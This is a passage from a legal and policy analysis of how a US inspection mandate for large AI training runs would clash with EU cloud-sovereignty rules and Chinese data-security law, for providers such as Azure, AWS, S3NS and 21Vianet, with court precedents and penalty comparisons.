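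- It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud providers.
- It gives them equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would struggle to meet several of these today. The EU's data-protection decision on the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, and the draft requires the Commission to examine such limits. US sanctions bind American companies abroad. US export controls restrict the supply of advanced technology, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two models. American providers are therefore already unlikely to qualify at level 3, and an inspection mandate would add another obstacle.

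It could matter more for US allies. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the draft. If the Commission approved Britain, and Britain then copied an American rule requiring reports on every run above 10²⁶ operations, it would be doubtful whether Britain still met the second condition, which refers to Article 32. That article allows specific orders that a court can review, but probably not a general threshold rule. The Commission would have to repeal, amend or suspend the approval once information showed that Britain no longer qualified. Eurosmart (2026), an industry body for digital security companies, wants regular reviews of these approvals because the draft sets no fixed interval for them.

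### How a provider could lose its recognition

Suppose the AWS European Sovereign Cloud reached level 2 and the Commerce Department then issued a final rule requiring American companies and their foreign subsidiaries to report the customer, size and length of every training run above 10²⁶ operations.

Article 23 of the draft requires a recognised provider to report "any information or any material change in circumstances" that may affect its recognition. A new reporting duty under foreign law would be such a change. Amazon's German companies would have to notify their auditor and the national authority, presumably Germany's, "as soon as possible". They could not wait for the first American request, because the new law would itself be the change. A bill still before Congress probably would not trigger the duty to notify, since it imposes no obligations yet.

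The auditor would then decide whether to amend or revoke its opinion, and the authority would do the same with the recognition. Another member state that suspected a breach could ask the German authority to investigate, and the authority would have two months to answer. A revocation would stay in a public register for five years. If Amazon said nothing, it could face fines and claims for compensation from its customers.

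Amazon would have a good argument for keeping the recognition. Most public bodies use the cloud for email, records and websites, none of which comes near 10²⁶ operations. Amazon could bar runs of that size from the recognised service, and it would then have nothing to report about those customers. This argument would fail if the mandate set a much lower threshold, or if it required telemetry from every cluster so that officials could look for hidden training.

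Article 23 has no exception for orders that a foreign court forbids a provider to disclose, so a provider under an American secrecy order would have to break either that order or its European duty to report. A published inspection rule would avoid this conflict.

A mandate would also affect Microsoft, Google and Amazon at once, which makes the threat of losing recognition much less credible than if it applied to only one of them. Article 30 lets a public body buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if a recognised service would cost disproportionately more. The three companies dominate the European market, so many buyers could plausibly claim one of these exceptions if all three lost recognition.

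### Most commercial training runs fall outside

The draft would require every public body to choose a service with at least assurance level 1 when it buys cloud computing for its own exclusive use. Member states would assess which activities matter to public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health, and those activities would need a service at level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

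The German company in the running example is a private developer, so it could use any service to train its model. The rules would apply if a defence ministry rented the 20,000 chips to train its own model. But some of the largest publicly funded runs may never use a commercial cloud, because the draft reserves time on Europe's public supercomputers for "frontier AI priority projects" backed by at least three member states.

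Private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and transport may carry out the same kind of risk assessment voluntarily. The Commission could make assessments and protective measures compulsory for some of these companies by delegated act, after consulting member states. A bank training its own model might then need a recognised service. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, supports the Act but wants improvements on several points, including its possible indirect effects on private companies. The Commission expects regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements over time.

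The draft also covers the service through which a customer uses an AI system but not the underlying model. A ministry could therefore run a model on a level 4 service even if the developer had trained it in an ordinary Azure region under full US inspection.

### Negotiations and the transatlantic dispute

The Act is still a proposal after the December 2026 Council meeting and is not yet binding. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, and adoption is planned for late 2027. Member states would have a year from its entry into force to finish their first risk assessments, and public bodies that needed a different service would have up to 12 months to move. On that timetable, some would not move until late 2029.

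A European Parliament briefing by Tristan Marcelin, updated on 18 November, finds that several EU stakeholders support the proposal. Critics, mostly from outside the EU, worry about losing market access and call it discriminatory. The Commission responds that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. That argument is stronger for a defence ministry than for the level 1 minimum, which would apply to every public body whatever it does.

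Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued the American case in two memos. One, from July 2026, addressed European fears of a "kill switch", a US government order for American companies to cut off customers in Europe. The other, dated 23 November, defended the CLOUD Act. That law is fairly easy to defend because providers have made few disclosures under it, but this defence would not apply to a general inspection mandate. The kill-switch fear is harder to dismiss after the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

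The cost of the Act is hard to forecast because it depends heavily on how many public bodies must leave American providers, and member states will not decide that until they carry out their risk assessments.

The Commission argues that cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing will offset the costs to public authorities. This looks optimistic, at least for the first years, when agencies would pay to move their systems to smaller providers. The exception for disproportionate cost should limit this expense, but every agency that uses it stays with a provider exposed to foreign law.

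European companies disagree about how strict the final text should be. Connect Europe asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements, while CISPE wants the loopholes closed. For training runs, the most important change would be to apply the ban on foreign control to every subcontractor that operates the machines, whether or not it can read sensitive data. Otherwise, an American subcontractor to a level 3 service could still hold the rental records and power readings that a US inspector would want.

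## Chinese data-security law and foreign inspections

Chinese law is stricter than the EU's. A provider in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body unless a Chinese authority approves, and this ban covers both rental records and model weights. An inspection would also face export reviews, secrecy law and an April 2026 decree against foreign "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". These laws give much weaker protection against inspection when a Chinese company trains its model abroad.

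### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in a data centre near Beijing, and the US government wants to know how large the run is. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids "domestic organizations and individuals" to tell it without approval (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, 2021). The ban applies to the developer, the data-centre operator, the Chinese subsidiary of an American company, and the staff of all three.

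The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so it covers both invoices and power traces. It makes no exception for trivial material. Some lawyers think even a single email or photograph needs approval, according to Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfer of Evidence from Mainland China under International Commercial Dispute Resolution* (2024).

Article 36 covers only data stored in mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong and Macao. *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021), a law firm's guide, concludes that the article generally does not cover data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly on a foreign server. According to the guide, however, a company that first sends files stored in China to its foreign headquarters still needs approval before those files go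 to a foreign agency.

If an American parent retrieves the records itself, the Chinese subsidiary's liability depends on whether it controlled the data, knew about the disclosure or agreed to it. Zhou and colleagues leave open what happens if the parent acts entirely alone.

Earlier drafts covered only data that a foreign authority had requested. The final text dropped that condition, so a provider that noticed a suspicious training run in Beijing could not volunteer information about it to a foreign authority either.

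Article 48 sets the penalties for a breach. The authorities give the company a warning and may fine it 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan, and they may also suspend the business or revoke its licence. The managers and employees responsible face fines of up to 500,000 yuan each. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the maximum company fine is small beside the $174 million assumed earlier as the price of a run this size:

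5,000,000 ÷ 6.8 ≈ $735,000, or about 0.4% of the price

A provider would worry more about its licence, and its staff in China about their own liability.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information, which would cover the names and log-ins in an account file. Fines under that law are much larger, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

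### Whether a US inspectorate counts as law enforcement

Neither law defines a foreign "law enforcement" body. The Ministry of Justice has published answers to common questions about foreign evidence requests, but they concern civil and commercial cases. 周 (2024), in *国际诉讼中,数据跨境传输如何做到合规?*, summarises the March 2023 version, which directs foreign courts to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. That version does not settle the status of an AI inspectorate.

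Lawyers read the term broadly. Mayer Brown includes securities regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zhou and colleagues would include any executive branch of the US government, and they say that even financial filings to the SEC need approval. A literal reading would therefore cover much ordinary business.

China's own export rules support the broad reading. The 2024 regulation on dual-use items (goods and technology with civilian and military uses) describes the Ministry of Commerce's supervision of exports as "law enforcement" and calls its inspectors "law enforcement officers". CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) gives the text in English. If "law enforcement" covers China's export-control officials, it should also cover their American counterparts at BIS. A new US inspectorate with power to demand reports and penalise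 providers would probably count too. There would be a stronger case for excluding a scientific body that received voluntary reports and had no enforcement powers, unless it passed the reports to an enforcement agency.

Article 38 of the same regulation has a more specific rule for export-control inspections. Chinese citizens and companies must immediately tell the Ministry of Commerce if a foreign government asks for a visit, an on-site inspection or anything else related to export controls. They may not agree without the ministry's consent, which US officials already need for their end-use visits in China. An unauthorised visit can cost a company up to 3 million yuan, and in the worst cases the company must suspend operations. If the US government made telemetry a condition of a chip licence, Article 38 would apply whether or not BIS counted as law enforcement under Article 36. It would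 not cover a safety inspection unrelated to export controls.

### Who gives approval

The Data Security Law doesn't name the approving authority, and the procedure depends on the type of case. CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), by lawyers at Jingtian & Gongcheng, describes the practice as of July 2025.

In a criminal case, a Chinese company that receives a direct foreign request must report it within 30 days to a review office under the Ministry of Justice. If the company wants to provide evidence to protect its own interests, the office has 60 days to decide, or longer in complex cases. Even an application approved on schedule would miss the 15-day deadline in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

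Sending evidence abroad for civil cases has become easier. Mayer Brown describes a 2022 application that the Ministry of Justice reviewed with the Supreme People's Court and the internet regulator, a process that could take months. By mid-2025 the ministry had stopped handling such applications. Companies now follow the ordinary procedures for exporting data, and data below the thresholds needs no further approval.

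Neither procedure would cover a report on a training run, because the report would not be for a prosecution or a lawsuit. The CTILS guide notes that requests can also come from administrative investigations but gives no procedure for them. A provider would have to ask the Ministry of Justice and its own industry regulator, and neither would have a deadline to answer.

### Important data and state secrets

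China also restricts data exports regardless of the recipient, so the rules apply even when an American company sends data to its own headquarters. Companies must pass a security assessment before they export large amounts of personal information or "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The fine for illegally exporting important data can reach 10 million yuan, twice the maximum under Article 48.

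The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, says in a 2022 question-and-answer document, *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, that data leaves the country if someone abroad can access it, even if it stays on a Chinese server. An engineer in Seattle who watched a live feed of power readings from Beijing would therefore be receiving exported data.

Power readings do not obviously count as important data, and rules issued in March 2024 let a company treat its data as ordinary unless the authorities have told it otherwise or published a list that includes it. But such lists can cover operating records. The Beijing government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) includes the usage, billing and running times of car-charging stations once they cover a large enough share of an area. Regulators could apply the same reasoning to telemetry from large AI data centres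 and to the weights of a leading Chinese model.

Chinese authorities enforce these rules against foreign companies. In September 2025 police fined Dior's Shanghai subsidiary for sending data abroad without the required screening, among other failings, according to Chambers' *The Dior Case*.

If the training run is for the armed forces or a ministry, its code, data or even its existence may be a state secret. The secrecy law then applies as well, and the ordinary export procedures are no longer available.

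### Rules against foreign jurisdiction

China has built up a separate set of rules against foreign sanctions and other foreign laws that apply to Chinese companies. The main measures are:

| Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blocking rules (January 2021) | A duty to report foreign restrictions on trade with third countries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Countermeasures against people and organisations behind discriminatory foreign measures |
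| Implementing rules for that law (March 2025) | Penalties for companies that ignore the countermeasures, including limits on exchanging data |
| Decree 834 (April 2026) | Investigations of foreign measures or supply cut-offs that harm Chinese supply chains |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | A ban on carrying out or assisting "improper" foreign jurisdiction |

*中国反外国制裁法の実施規定の公布について* (2025), by the Japanese export-control research centre CISTEC, warned that China's March 2025 rules implementing its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law could worsen the conflict companies face between Chinese law and other countries' laws. The law targets discriminatory measures, so it would apply more readily to a US rule that singles out Chinese customers than to an inspection mandate covering every training run above 10²⁶ operations.

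Under Decree 835, a foreign measure does not have to be discriminatory to be found improper. Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) translates the decree's first six articles. The Ministry of Justice and other agencies consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and they may consider any other relevant factor. If they find the measure improper, the ministry can announce this, and nobody may then carry it out or help carry it out. Chinese citizens and companies can apply for an exemption in special circumstances.

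*特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, a commentary from the state-media outlet Huanqiu, confirms that the decree covers data and gives the example of a foreign court that bypasses treaties to demand sensitive data stored in China. It says companies that defy a prohibition order can be fined and lose access to government contracts, trade and cross-border data transfers. Chinese companies harmed when someone complies with the foreign measure can also sue for compensation.

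The decree's first use is the closest precedent for an inspection of training runs. On 15 May 2026 the Ministry of Justice objected to an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. According to China Justice Observer (2026), the ministry found that EU regulators had improperly compelled Chinese banks to hand over internal data stored in China, and it barred everyone in China from complying. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports that on 19 August the ministry made a second announcement about EU subsidy investigations.

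Those investigators were administrative officials examining market competition, a less sensitive subject than the training of a leading AI model. The ministry could easily object to a US inspectorate on the same grounds, without first deciding whether the inspectorate was a law-enforcement body under Article 36.

### US clouds inside China

American cloud companies do not run their mainland Chinese services themselves, because China has long restricted foreign ownership of such businesses. Microsoft licenses its technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company, which operates Azure in China and signs the contracts with customers. Amazon's partners are Sinnet in Beijing and Ningxia Western Cloud Data (NWCD) in Ningxia. Sinnet bought the physical equipment for the Beijing service from Amazon in 2017. Google has no cloud region in mainland China.

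These services are separate from the companies' global clouds. A customer needs a Chinese account, and the local operator keeps the account files, invoices and logs. The American company supplies software and support, and 21Vianet can give Microsoft engineers temporary, supervised access to fix a fault. This resembles the arrangement at Bleu and S3NS in France.

If the US government ordered Microsoft to report the training run near Beijing, Microsoft might therefore have only records of licence fees, which indicate total usage, and perhaps some support records. It would have to produce any records already in the United States. US courts would have less reason to find that it controlled the records held by 21Vianet, because it does not own that company. A contractual right to audit 21Vianet's usage could extend Microsoft's control somewhat, depending on terms that are not public.

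The US government could also seek the records directly from the operator. 21Vianet's parent company, VNET, is listed on Nasdaq, which gives US regulators some leverage over it, but Article 36 would forbid 21Vianet to hand over the records without approval.

This separation may weaken. In 2024 China lifted the limit on foreign ownership of data-centre services in a few pilot zones. If Amazon or Microsoft set up a wholly owned service there, the parent would probably control its records under US law. The subsidiary would still be a domestic organisation under Chinese law, so it would face the conflict that the licensing arrangement mostly avoids.

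### A Chinese company training in Malaysia

If the Chinese company rents its 20,000 chips from an American provider in Malaysia, the provider needs a US licence under the November 2026 remote-access rule, and BIS might demand reports on the run as a condition. The table shows which Chinese rules would still apply.

| Chinese rule | Does it follow the company to Malaysia? |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not for data stored only in Malaysia; yes for records and copies kept in China |
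| Data-export reviews | Yes, before the company sends important data or large amounts of personal information from China |
| Article 38 of the dual-use regulation | Yes for the Chinese company and its Chinese staff; not for the American provider |
| Blocking rules of 2021 | Yes, if a US rule restricts its normal business with a Malaysian company |
| Decree 835 | Yes, and it can also reach the provider, if China finds the US measure improper |
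| Outbound-investment rules of July 2026 | Yes if the company builds or buys a data centre; probably not if it only rents |

The American provider can report its own account files and rental records without breaching Article 36, because the files and records are in Malaysia and the provider is not a Chinese organisation. The export reviews apply to data leaving China but do not stop a foreign provider from disclosing it later. The Data Security Law also has a general clause on activities abroad that harm China's national security, which the Chinese authorities could invoke if the provider handed over the weights of a strategically important model. The clause would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in China.

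The Ministry of Commerce's blocking rules, *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), fit this case unusually well because they cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries. If the American provider operates through a Malaysian subsidiary and refuses service because BIS has denied a licence, the Chinese company must report the restriction to the ministry within 30 days. The ministry could then decide whether to order companies not to comply with it. The ministry issued its first such order in 2026, against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

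Only Decree 835 puts much direct pressure on the American provider. It applies to people who help carry out improper measures inside or outside China, according to *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a law-firm guide for foreign banks (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026). China can put foreign companies that promote or take part in such measures on a list of "malicious entities", freeze their Chinese assets and restrict their business there. That is a serious threat to Amazon or Microsoft, which earn money in China, but a much smaller one to a Malaysian operator with no Chinese business. But any operator that ignored BIS could lose its supply of chips, so most would probably obey the United States.

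If the Chinese company owned the data centre and only the chips were American, it would hold the records itself. A Malaysian subsidiary might fall outside Article 38 because it is not a Chinese legal person, but its Chinese managers would still need the ministry's consent for a US inspection.

The outbound-investment rules would also apply to a data centre the company built. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that the rules require investors to comply with controls on technology and data exports, including controls on technology they license to a foreign subsidiary or contribute as capital. Investments involving sensitive technology or data can face a national-security review. These checks give China some influence over which models its companies train abroad, but they do not keep US officials out of a Malaysian data centre.

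### How the Chinese rule differs from the EU's

The most important difference from Article 32 of the EU Data Act is that a provider in China may not disclose data without approval, even if the authorities never respond. Article 32 lets a provider disclose without approval if the order meets the article's conditions or creates no conflict with EU or national law.

China's rule also covers more data. Article 32 applies only to non-personal data, and a provider might argue that it doesn't cover the provider's own rental records. Article 36 covers every record stored in mainland China, whoever owns it, and a parallel rule covers personal information. Both rules are weak once data is abroad, but China's is less weak if Zhou and colleagues are right that files sent to headquarters still need approval.

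The EU conditions limit what the authorities can decide as well as what providers can do. Article 36 refers to treaties, equality and reciprocity but gives no test for approving or refusing a request. A company that disputes an export assessment can ask for a second one, whose result is final and, according to 周, cannot be challenged in court. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China has similar objections to Decree 835, citing its "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

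This discretion makes Chinese law hard to predict but easier to adapt. The Chinese government could approve a particular inspection without changing the law, whereas a German authority could not make a general US reporting rule satisfy Article 32 just by approving it.

### Chinese clouds abroad

China can also compel its own cloud companies to produce data. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state-security authorities need data for an investigation or for national security. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work.

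If the German company rented its chips from Alibaba Cloud in Frankfurt, a Chinese demand for its records would raise the same conflict as an American one, and Article 32 would apply on the same terms. The Chinese demand might be less likely to meet Article 32's conditions, because Article 35 requires "strict approval procedures" but does not provide for a court to weigh the provider's objections. The United States would also have a claim, because a Chinese-owned provider would need a licence to obtain the chips.

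The two governments describe these powers very differently. In the American account, the CLOUD Act requires a specific order under rules that a court can enforce, while Chinese companies must help their security services without comparable independent review. The US Justice Department relied on this concern in a 2025 rule that restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China. The American account is strongest for criminal warrants and weaker for Section 702, which requires no individual warrant.

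The main Chinese objection is that the United States takes data from other countries through companies instead of asking those countries' governments. Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access* translates a 2022 article by the researcher Zhang Peng that sets out this position. It cites China's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, which says states should not obtain data in other countries through companies without those countries' permission. Pekingnology's editor argues that China has thereby promised not to ask its own technology companies for data abroad.

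This would be an important limit if China followed it, but the initiative is a diplomatic statement and does not amend Article 35. Chinese practice has not always matched it. According to China Justice Observer, rules from 2016 let police extract data online from servers abroad when they could not reach the machines themselves. Police rules from 2019 appear to narrow this to publicly available data. A German customer of a Chinese cloud therefore has no obvious way to enforce China's published promise of restraint in a Chinese court.

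## What happens when a US order and local law conflict

A US court can order a company to produce records even if another country's law forbids it. The court first weighs the two countries' interests, and in the closest precedent, a 2019 case about Chinese banks, it found that the American interest outweighed China's. Many reports on training runs would cause no conflict, because the American parent already holds the basic records. Conflicts arise when a mandate requires live measurements or model weights, or when a separate European company keeps the records. In China, even a requirement to name the customer creates a conflict.

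### The CLOUD Act's motion to quash

A provider that objects to an order under the US *CLOUD Act* (2018) has 14 days to ask the court to cancel ("quash") or modify it. The court can agree only if it finds that the disclosure would break the law of a "qualifying foreign government", that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that the interests of justice favour the change.

A foreign government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Germany and China do not, so the German company's provider could not use this motion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, each country in an agreement removes legal barriers to the other's qualifying orders. The motion is therefore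 available mainly where an agreement has already removed most of the legal conflict.

For every other country, the Act leaves in place the older doctrine of comity, which is the weight a court gives to another country's law when an order would breach that law.

### Aérospatiale and the comity factors

The leading case began with the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa in 1980. The people injured sued the makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for documents kept in France. The companies replied that a 1968 French law, the blocking statute, made it a crime to hand over the documents, and that the plaintiffs had to request them through the Hague Evidence Convention.

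The Supreme Court disagreed in 1987, in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*. It held that the convention was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order production. But it told judges to examine the facts and the interests of both countries in each case, and listed five factors:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
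- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important US interests, or compliance would harm those of the other country

Many courts also consider how much hardship the company faces abroad and whether it has acted in good faith. Judges have a lot of freedom because there is no formula for combining the factors.

### Three Chinese banks

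In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed three Chinese banks. Investigators believed that a Chinese front company had used the banks to move dollars for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, but they did not suspect the banks themselves of a crime. Two of the banks had American branches. The third had only a dollar-payment account at an American bank, so the government relied on a section of the Patriot Act that covers records related to such accounts.

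Chinese law let the banks release the records only if the United States asked through a legal-assistance agreement between the two countries. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the court promising to handle a request promptly, but the US government declined to make one. Over the previous decade it had sent China 50 requests for bank records. It received no relevant records in response to 35 of them, and considered most of the responses to the other 15 late or inadequate.

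In March 2019, the district court ordered the banks to comply with the subpoenas. The judge accepted that the records came from outside the United States and that the banks had acted in good faith. But the subpoenas covered specific records that investigators badly needed, and the judge thought that stopping North Korea's weapons programme mattered more than Chinese bank secrecy. The judge also found that the banks faced little risk of serious punishment in China, because there was no known case of a state-owned Chinese company suffering severely for obeying a foreign court.

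The banks still refused. In April the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, held them in contempt and fined each one $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines during the appeal. Good faith did not excuse them, and the judge warned that the fines could rise if they did not work. At that rate, a provider that held out for the German company's whole run would pay:

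145 × $50,000 = $7.25 million

This is about 4% of the $174 million that the customer would pay for the run at the assumed price.

The government could also take the harsher step of cutting off the third bank's access to the American bank account. It had not tried to do so by August 2019, when Freshfields published *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas for records*. A cloud operator that depends on American chips is in a similar position, because losing its supplier would harm it much more than a daily fine.

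The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the orders in July 2019. It described the decision as "a hard call" and considered only whether the district judge had abused her discretion, so another judge could weigh similar facts differently. In 1987 the same appeals court protected a foreign state-owned bank from a contempt order on fairly similar facts. But that case involved an ordinary criminal investigation, and the bank's manager could testify about much of what the grand jury wanted to know.

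### A Canadian order for data in France

In April 2024, an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Canadian police customer information linked to four IP addresses. The data was stored in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted account details and metadata, not the contents of any communication, so the order roughly corresponds to depth 1 and part of depth 2.

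According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the French economy ministry wrote twice that direct disclosure would violate the blocking statute, which carries penalties of up to six months in prison and €90,000 in fines. OVHcloud had already secured the data, and the French justice ministry promised to speed up a request through official channels.

In September 2025 the judge ordered both companies to comply anyway. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group does business there and presents itself as a single global company. She gave the blocking statute little weight because France rarely enforces it. In October OVHcloud applied to a higher court, which does not appear to have published a decision.

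*What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, criticises the ruling. The main precedent for a virtual presence involved Craigslist, which had already said it would obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud objected from the start. The lawyer also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that the subsidiary's past help to the police was a courtesy. If courts treat such help as proof of control, subsidiaries will stop helping. These objections are strong, particularly because France was offering to provide the data quickly, whereas the American judge in the banks case had a record of failed requests to China.

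Other governments have similar powers. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* points to a British law on electronic data stored abroad, and to EU rules that let a court in one member state order data from a provider in another.

### From one investigation to a standing duty

All of these orders sought evidence for a particular investigation. The comity factors fit a general inspection mandate less well, and some would favor the provider. The bank subpoenas specified accounts and dates, but an inspection rule would cover every run above 10²⁶ operations without identifying anyone in particular. The German company's records also would not be essential to a criminal case.

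Two other factors would favour the US government. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the president on national security, and a president would surely defend a mandate on those grounds. Because the legal-assistance treaties cover only crimes, the government could also argue that it had no other official way to get the records. The provider could reply that US officials could ask the German government or the developer for them.

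The factors may also apply too late to help. A judge uses them to decide whether to enforce a demand. Under a regulation, Congress or the Commerce Department has already decided what the provider must report, and a provider that misses the deadline breaks the law before any judge has weighed the factors.

Foreign law would still matter in two ways. First, courts presume that Congress does not mean its laws to apply abroad, so a mandate might not bind a German subsidiary unless Congress made clear that it should. Second, the latest *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law on foreign relations, says courts may excuse a violation or reduce the sanction if foreign law compelled the violation. But the company must have acted in good faith to avoid the conflict and must be likely to face severe sanctions abroad. Article 32 of the EU Data Act has produced no known fines, and German fines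 for breaching it would be low. An American judge could easily conclude that the risk is small, as the Canadian judge did about the French statute.

The American penalties could be far larger. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the 2024 proposal carried both civil and criminal penalties. The emergency-powers law behind it allows a civil fine of a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the rental counted as the transaction, the maximum would be:

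2 × $174 million = $348 million

### The same run in four places

Suppose Congress passed a mandate with these penalties, covering American providers and the foreign companies they control. Providers would have to report the customer and size of every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and officials could demand telemetry, code or weights. The German company might train its model in an ordinary Azure region in Frankfurt, in Amazon's separately staffed European Sovereign Cloud, or with S3NS, the French operator of Google's software. A fourth option, if enough chips were available there, is Azure in China, which 21Vianet runs under licence from Microsoft.

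| Setting | Depth | Who receives the order, and can it comply? | Local rule against it | Local penalty for complying | US penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in Frankfurt | 1 and 2 | Microsoft; yes, from its own records | Usually none, but the GDPR for people's names and log-ins | GDPR fine if it sends personal data unlawfully | Up to $348 million |
| | 3 | Microsoft; yes, perhaps with a new data feed | Article 32, if the readings are trade secrets | Small fine, damages to the customer | Up to $348 million |
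| | 4 | Microsoft; yes, unless confidential computing prevents it | Article 32 and trade-secrets law; GDPR for training data | Possibly very large damages, GDPR fine | Up to $348 million |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | 1 and 2 | Amazon; through its German subsidiary, or a rough size from group accounts | Possibly Article 32; GDPR for names and log-ins | Small fine, damages, GDPR fine | Up to $348 million |
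| | 3 | Amazon; through the subsidiary | Article 32, if the readings are trade secrets | Small fine, damages | Up to $348 million |
| | 4 | Amazon; only if its hardware and any customer-held keys allow it | Article 32 and trade-secrets law; GDPR for training data | Possibly very large damages, GDPR fine | Up to $348 million, unless a court accepts that it cannot comply |
| S3NS in France | 1 and 2 | Google, which has no records; S3NS could comply but is outside the mandate | French blocking statute; possibly Article 32 | Up to six months in prison and €90,000 | None under the mandate |
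| | 3 | As above | Blocking statute and Article 32 | As above, plus damages | None under the mandate |
| | 4 | As above, but S3NS may lack the keys | As above, plus trade-secrets law and the GDPR | As above, plus GDPR fine | None under the mandate |
| Azure in China | 1 and 2 | Microsoft, which has only licence totals; 21Vianet has the records | Article 36 of the Data Security Law | Up to 5 million yuan, loss of licence | None for Microsoft if it does not control the records |
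| | 3 | As above | Article 36 and data-export rules | As above | As above |
| | 4 | As above, but 21Vianet may lack the keys | As above, and secrecy law if the run is for the state | Up to 10 million yuan if the weights are "important data" | As above |

For a run in Frankfurt, Microsoft can report at depths 1 and 2 from files it already holds in the United States. Article 32 does not cover those copies, so Microsoft would mainly have to leave out the names of individual engineers. A mandate that stopped at depth 2 would cause little legal conflict where a run of this size would most likely happen.

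Amazon's sovereign cloud makes the same facts harder to get, because Amazon would have to instruct its German subsidiary to send them. The subsidiary's managers would have good reason to refuse only if sending them were illegal, which is unclear for rental records. Even if it were illegal, a US court could find that Amazon controls the records because it can replace the managers, and Amazon would then have to break either US or local law.

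The United States may have no one it can order to allow an inspection at S3NS. Google's 5% stake does not give it control. American officials could try S3NS's owner, Thales, which does business in the United States. But unless a company is incorporated or has its main base there, US courts generally have jurisdiction only if the dispute arises from its American business. The third Chinese bank met this test because the records concerned its American account. A German company's training run on French machines has no such link to Thales's American sales, although Congress could try to write a broader rule into the mandate. It would be easier to use the export rules on chips, which would force S3NS to choose between keeping its chip supply and obeying French law.

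In China, Microsoft mostly avoids the conflict because 21Vianet holds the records. The banks case suggests that letters from the Ministry of Justice would not be enough to protect 21Vianet if a US court claimed jurisdiction over it.

In Europe, the US penalty for refusing an order is much larger than the local penalty for complying. A provider that compared a US penalty of $348 million with a German fine of €500,000 would obey the United States. At depth 4, the customer is a bigger deterrent to complying than the fine, because leaked weights could be worth more than the rental itself.

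### The provider's options

A provider has the least to lose by complying with a US order at depths 1 and 2 in an ordinary European region. At depth 4, it would risk facing a damages claim and harming its reputation with every other European customer. If the draft Cloud and AI Development Act becomes law, the provider could also lose recognition for public contracts.

Going to court delays compliance. The Chinese banks received their subpoenas about 19 months before the appeals court ruled, and OVHcloud's order was 17 months old when the first judge upheld it. The German company's training run takes less than five months, so a court case could easily outlast it. A demand for live telemetry would then fail unless a judge required the company to provide it in the meantime. The records and weights would still exist after the case, and fines for missed reports could accumulate while it continued.

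A provider could also challenge the mandate itself. The CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, argued that the 2024 proposal exceeded the emergency-powers law in two ways. It would have required providers to check American customers to find out who was foreign, and it would have regulated the flow of "informational materials", which the law bars the president from doing. The first argument concerns customers in the United States, so it would not help a provider much in Frankfurt. The second might limit demands for published material, but it would be hard to apply to a bill for chip-hours. Neither argument would work against a new statute that did not rely on emergency powers.

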